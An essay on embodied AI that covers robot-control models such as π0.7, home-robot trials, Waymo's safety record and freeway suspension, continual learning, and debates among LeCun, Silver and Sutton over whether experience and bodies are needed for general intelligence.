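A body is of little use to a machine that can't control it. Traditional factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has specified, but many newer robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that has learned to pick up red pencils and, ideally, can also pick up blue ones without new training.

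Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe how they trained such a model. They started with a network that had already learned from text and images, so it had some information about mugs and zucchini before it controlled anything. Human operators then steered robots by remote control through tasks such as folding a shirt. The computer recorded the camera images, the joint positions, the instruction and the operator's commands. In training, the model receives the recent images and joint positions *o* and the instruction and other context *C*, and has to predict the commands *a* that came next. Training adjusts the model's numbers *θ* to make this quantity as large as possible:

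E[log *π_θ*(*a* | *o*, *C*)]

Here *π_θ*(*a* | *o*, *C*) is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded commands, and E is the average over all the recordings. The model therefore becomes more likely to do what the operator did in the same situation.

In use, the model produces 50 commands at a time, which is one second of movement on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and then the model produces a new set from new pictures. If a towel slips, the new pictures show it and the next commands can change.

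A robot that only copies good demonstrations may not learn how to recover from its own mistakes. Physical Intelligence therefore trained one model, π*0.6, by trial and error on tasks such as making espresso. A later model, π0.7, learned partly from recordings of those attempts and from other recordings that included failures. People scored the recordings for quality from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. When the model is used, it is always asked for quality 5 and no mistakes. When the researchers added lower-quality laundry recordings, the model trained with these labels improved, while a version trained without the labels sometimes got worse.

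Robots can also practise in simulation, where a program calculates how a virtual robot and its surroundings would move. Thousands of copies can practise at once without breaking anything. But simulated physics never quite matches the real world, so a skill that works on the virtual robot may fail on the real one. To reduce this risk, engineers randomly vary the simulated friction, weights and lighting, hoping the robot will learn to handle a range of conditions that includes the real ones. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in this way to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. The real hand solved moderately scrambled cubes 60% of the time, but the hardest ones only 20%.

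### Unfamiliar homes

Developers test robots in places and on tasks that were not part of the training, to see whether they have learned a general skill or only a routine, such as making one particular bed. The robot-control model π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks it trained on, and 60–80% of the time at new tasks or at familiar tasks on a new robot.

In one test, π0.7 had to fold a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms, having learned laundry folding only on smaller robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who were also trying the task on those arms for the first time. On the smaller robot, operators had often tilted the gripper to pick up the cloth, but the model adapted to the large arms by gripping the cloth from straight above, which suited them better.

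The robot did less well when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the robot completed only part of the task on its own, after a few false starts, but did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then used those spoken instructions to train a second model to give the steps, and the robot could do the task without a person's help. They also searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, so the appliance was not entirely new to the robot. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data it is hard to say which tasks are new to it.

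In September 2026 the Californian company Figure sent humanoid robots into 30 homes they had never entered, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robots completed 56% of the tasks. A comparable model that had not first learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. Figure scored the trials blind and counted 237 successes in 420, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). The robots had practised the three chores elsewhere, so the test shows that they can cope with new rooms and objects, but not whether they can work out a new chore.

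A robot can be much more reliable at a narrower skill. News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) describes a wheeled robot called Memo that folded garments from baby clothes to size 8XL shirts. Its makers say it is still learning to reliably vacuum, fasten zips and make coffee.

These percentages can't be ranked because each company chose its own tasks. Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, makes the same complaint about robot demonstrations. Results also depend heavily on the test. Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a 2025 model, as able to clean up an unfamiliar kitchen, but *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that the model averaged 24% on a set of tasks it had not trained on. Even on tasks it had trained on, its results ranged from always taking meat off a grill to never placing cups on a holder.

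The results refute the claim that no machine can use a body to act in the everyday world. But robots still fall well short of a capable ten-year-old, who can clear a table in an unfamiliar house without practising first. It is also disputed whether the body is the machine's own in the sense that matters. π0.7 changes its grip when it controls the heavier arms, which shows that the body it controls affects what it does. Someone might call the arms its tools because it can control several kinds of robot, while an animal has one body for life.

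### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have far more practice in the physical world than household robots. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Rapaport proposed testing whether driverless cars have fewer serious accidents than people, and by that test they do well.

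On 11 November 2026, however, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to drive on city streets.

Most human drivers would understand at once why a line of patrol cars was blocking the road. Dreyfus would have expected this kind of mistake, since it concerns what a situation means. But the car had sensors and a body, and they were not enough to prevent the error. The error also does not show that a car must have a human upbringing to avoid it. Engineers could train the cars on more road closures, or combine their driving systems with a language model's information about what police do.

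### A past of its own

Training gives a language model something like a life history, but training usually ends before anyone uses the model. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, contrasts this with animals, which learn over seconds, hours and years. A model can use information from the current conversation, but this does not change its weights.

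Continuing to train a network on new tasks can damage what it learned earlier, because the same numbers store old and new skills. Human brains update their memories every day, partly during sleep, with little interference. Nobody has found an equally good general method for large models.

Developers partly get round this by storing memories outside the network's weights. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics explains that a robot carrying a plate to the dishwasher has to remember where the dishwasher is when it is out of sight. His team gave a robot a lasting 3D map of the home it was in, which helped it in unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence has added short-term and long-term memory to its models so they can do tasks lasting more than ten minutes. Ten minutes is very short compared with a life history, but nothing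 in the method sets a limit of ten minutes, or even ten years.

A machine's past would still differ from an animal's because engineers can copy, merge or erase it. Memo learns from a fleet of robots in the company's offices, so one robot can have a skill that another learned by making mistakes. The copied skill works as well as the original, although a critic may say that such a past belongs to no one in particular, which could matter to whether the robot is an individual with a biography.

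### A child's data and a model's

Yann LeCun thinks that children learn about the world so well because they take in so much of it. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, compares a four-year-old's visual data with the text that trains a language model. He assumes 16,000 waking hours, which is about 11 a day, and 2 million optic nerve fibres that each carry about one byte a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 1 ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

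By his figures, a typical language model trains on 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, at three bytes each. That is 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, slightly less than the child has received.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In an earlier version of the comparison, LeCun (2024) assumed that each optic nerve fibre carries ten bytes a second and that the model was trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each. Under those assumptions, the child had about 50 times as much data as the model. In the 2026 version the ratio fell to about 1.3, mostly because LeCun had changed his estimate for the optic nerve.

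Bytes are also a poor measure of what anyone learns. By this calculation, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives as many bytes as one who spends the hour building a tower. Blind children receive almost none of this visual data, yet they grow up generally intelligent. LeCun's answer, quoted in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, is that they get the data through touch. He may be right, but then no particular amount of *visual* data is necessary.

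Machines have plenty of video to learn from. According to LeCun, people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every 30 minutes, and V-JEPA 2, a model he helped develop, learned from a million hours, more than 60 times as many as a four-year-old has been awake. But children also act on the world. LeCun describes eight-month-olds who throw toy after toy from a high chair and watch them fall. YouTube videos don't record the muscle commands behind each throw.

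Data that connects movements with their results is much scarcer. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of recorded real-world movement, about as long as six four-year-olds have been awake in total. LeCun estimates that a person would need about 1.3 billion hours to read a language model's training text, some 13,000 times as long as the Xiaomi recordings. The Xiaomi model succeeded at only 57.4% of the tasks in RoboCasa365, a test in simulated kitchens, but this beat the previous best result by 10.8 percentage points.

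Companies therefore look for cheaper data. Sunday Robotics records people wearing sensor gloves that cost about $200 to make and have the same shape and sensors as the robot's hands. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% came from recordings of human behaviour. Robots can apparently learn about bodies partly from people's experience instead of their own, as language models learn about the world from people's writing.

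The machines are also expensive, which is a practical obstacle like the others. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* gives the price of NEO, a home robot from 1X, as $20,000, or $499 a month. At that price, few households will let a robot learn through mistakes that damage their belongings. Buyers can arrange for a human expert to supervise NEO remotely when a chore is too unfamiliar or complicated for it.

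### Experience as the route to general intelligence

Some researchers who put the most weight on experience are also among the most confident that machines can have it. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI has nearly exhausted what it can learn from human data. They define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They want agents that learn continuously over years and are rewarded for the results of their actions instead of a person's opinion of their answers. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

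In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that an agent that only imitates people inherits their mistakes. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it could have corrected this only by testing its ideas against the world. To show that learning from experience works, they cite AlphaProof, a program that started with about 100,000 human proofs, generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

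A proof checker gives clear, immediate feedback, but most of life does not. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind mastered closed problems such as Go but not open-ended ones. They suggest letting users choose which real-world signals count as success, and they believe today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a sufficient foundation. Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to train agents without any human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors.

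Silver and Sutton mainly claim that AI needs experience to *surpass* people. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, so their argument supports the premise that AGI needs experience less strongly than their paper's title suggests. It still gives the premise some support, because people also discover things by experiment, and an AGI would have to do the same.

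LeCun thinks the missing ingredient is a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a certain action. If *s* is a summary of the current situation and *a* is a possible action, the model predicts the next situation *s*′:

*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*)

A system with such a model can try out sequences of actions in advance and choose the one that should end closest to its goal. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun stresses that the summary has to leave out whatever nobody can predict. The law that relates a gas's pressure to its temperature works because it leaves out the position of every molecule. For the same reason, he thinks it is a mistake to build systems that try to generate every detail of a video, and he advises researchers who want human-level AI not to work on language models.

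π0.7 is some evidence against such a sharp division. It started from a model trained on text and images, and it often worked better when an image generator drew what the scene should look like a few seconds later. When it had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what it had seen in training, these pictures were essential. LeCun could reply that drawing a single goal is much easier than predicting the result of every movement.

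LeCun also recommends abandoning reinforcement learning in most cases, whereas Silver and Sutton base their whole programme on it. But all three agree that machines can get the experience they need. LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will one day match human intelligence in all domains, though he expects this to take a few conceptual breakthroughs. Brown University (2026) reports that investors have put more than $1 billion into his company, AMI Labs.

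*NeuroAI and Beyond* makes the strongest claim about bodies, hypothesising that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though it may not be sufficient. But its definition of embodiment includes physical, biological and simulated systems, as long as they act on their own, sense the results and keep their identity over time. A virtual creature in a virtual world could therefore qualify. The paper also proposes sensors for painful and pleasurable stimuli as a basis for artificial emotions.

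On all three views, the lack of experience is a technical problem. If they are right, current chatbots may never become AGI, but a machine that acts and learns in the world might. Bakshi lists 23 separate constraints on general intelligence and argues that progress on one does not bring progress on the others, so he doubts that adding a body would be enough. That would make AGI harder to build, but it would not make any of the constraints impossible for a machine to meet.

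### Signals and feelings

A critic can reply that none of these machines has experience in the proper sense, because a robot receives signals but feels nothing. When a robot touches a hot pan, a number rises and the robot moves its hand away, but it doesn't feel the pain a child would. Silver and Sutton list hunger and pain as possible reward signals alongside profit and website visits.

"Undergo" has more than one meaning, however. If it means being changed by what happens, a robot that avoids the pan afterwards has undergone something. If it means being harmed, a robot whose fingers melted in the heat would also have undergone something, although the damage would matter less to it than to an organism that has to keep itself alive. The critic presumably means that the robot does not *feel* the burn. The reply therefore relies on felt experience, and it does not count against the claim that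 machines can have senses, bodies and a past.

It also needs different support. Studies of how children learn by handling objects cannot show on their own that feelings produce the learning, because children get information, practice and feelings all at once. The critic would have to show that a robot with the same information and practice, but no feelings, would learn less.

The best evidence that feelings help people learn might be how little practice people need. LeCun points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and perhaps fear and pride help. But the teenager also has 17 years' experience of how objects move and what other people are likely to do, and a brain that evolution shaped for learning. Researchers can test how much earlier experience contributes by giving robots more of it. They can't yet test feelings this way, because nobody knows how to add them to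 a robot or how to tell whether they are already there.
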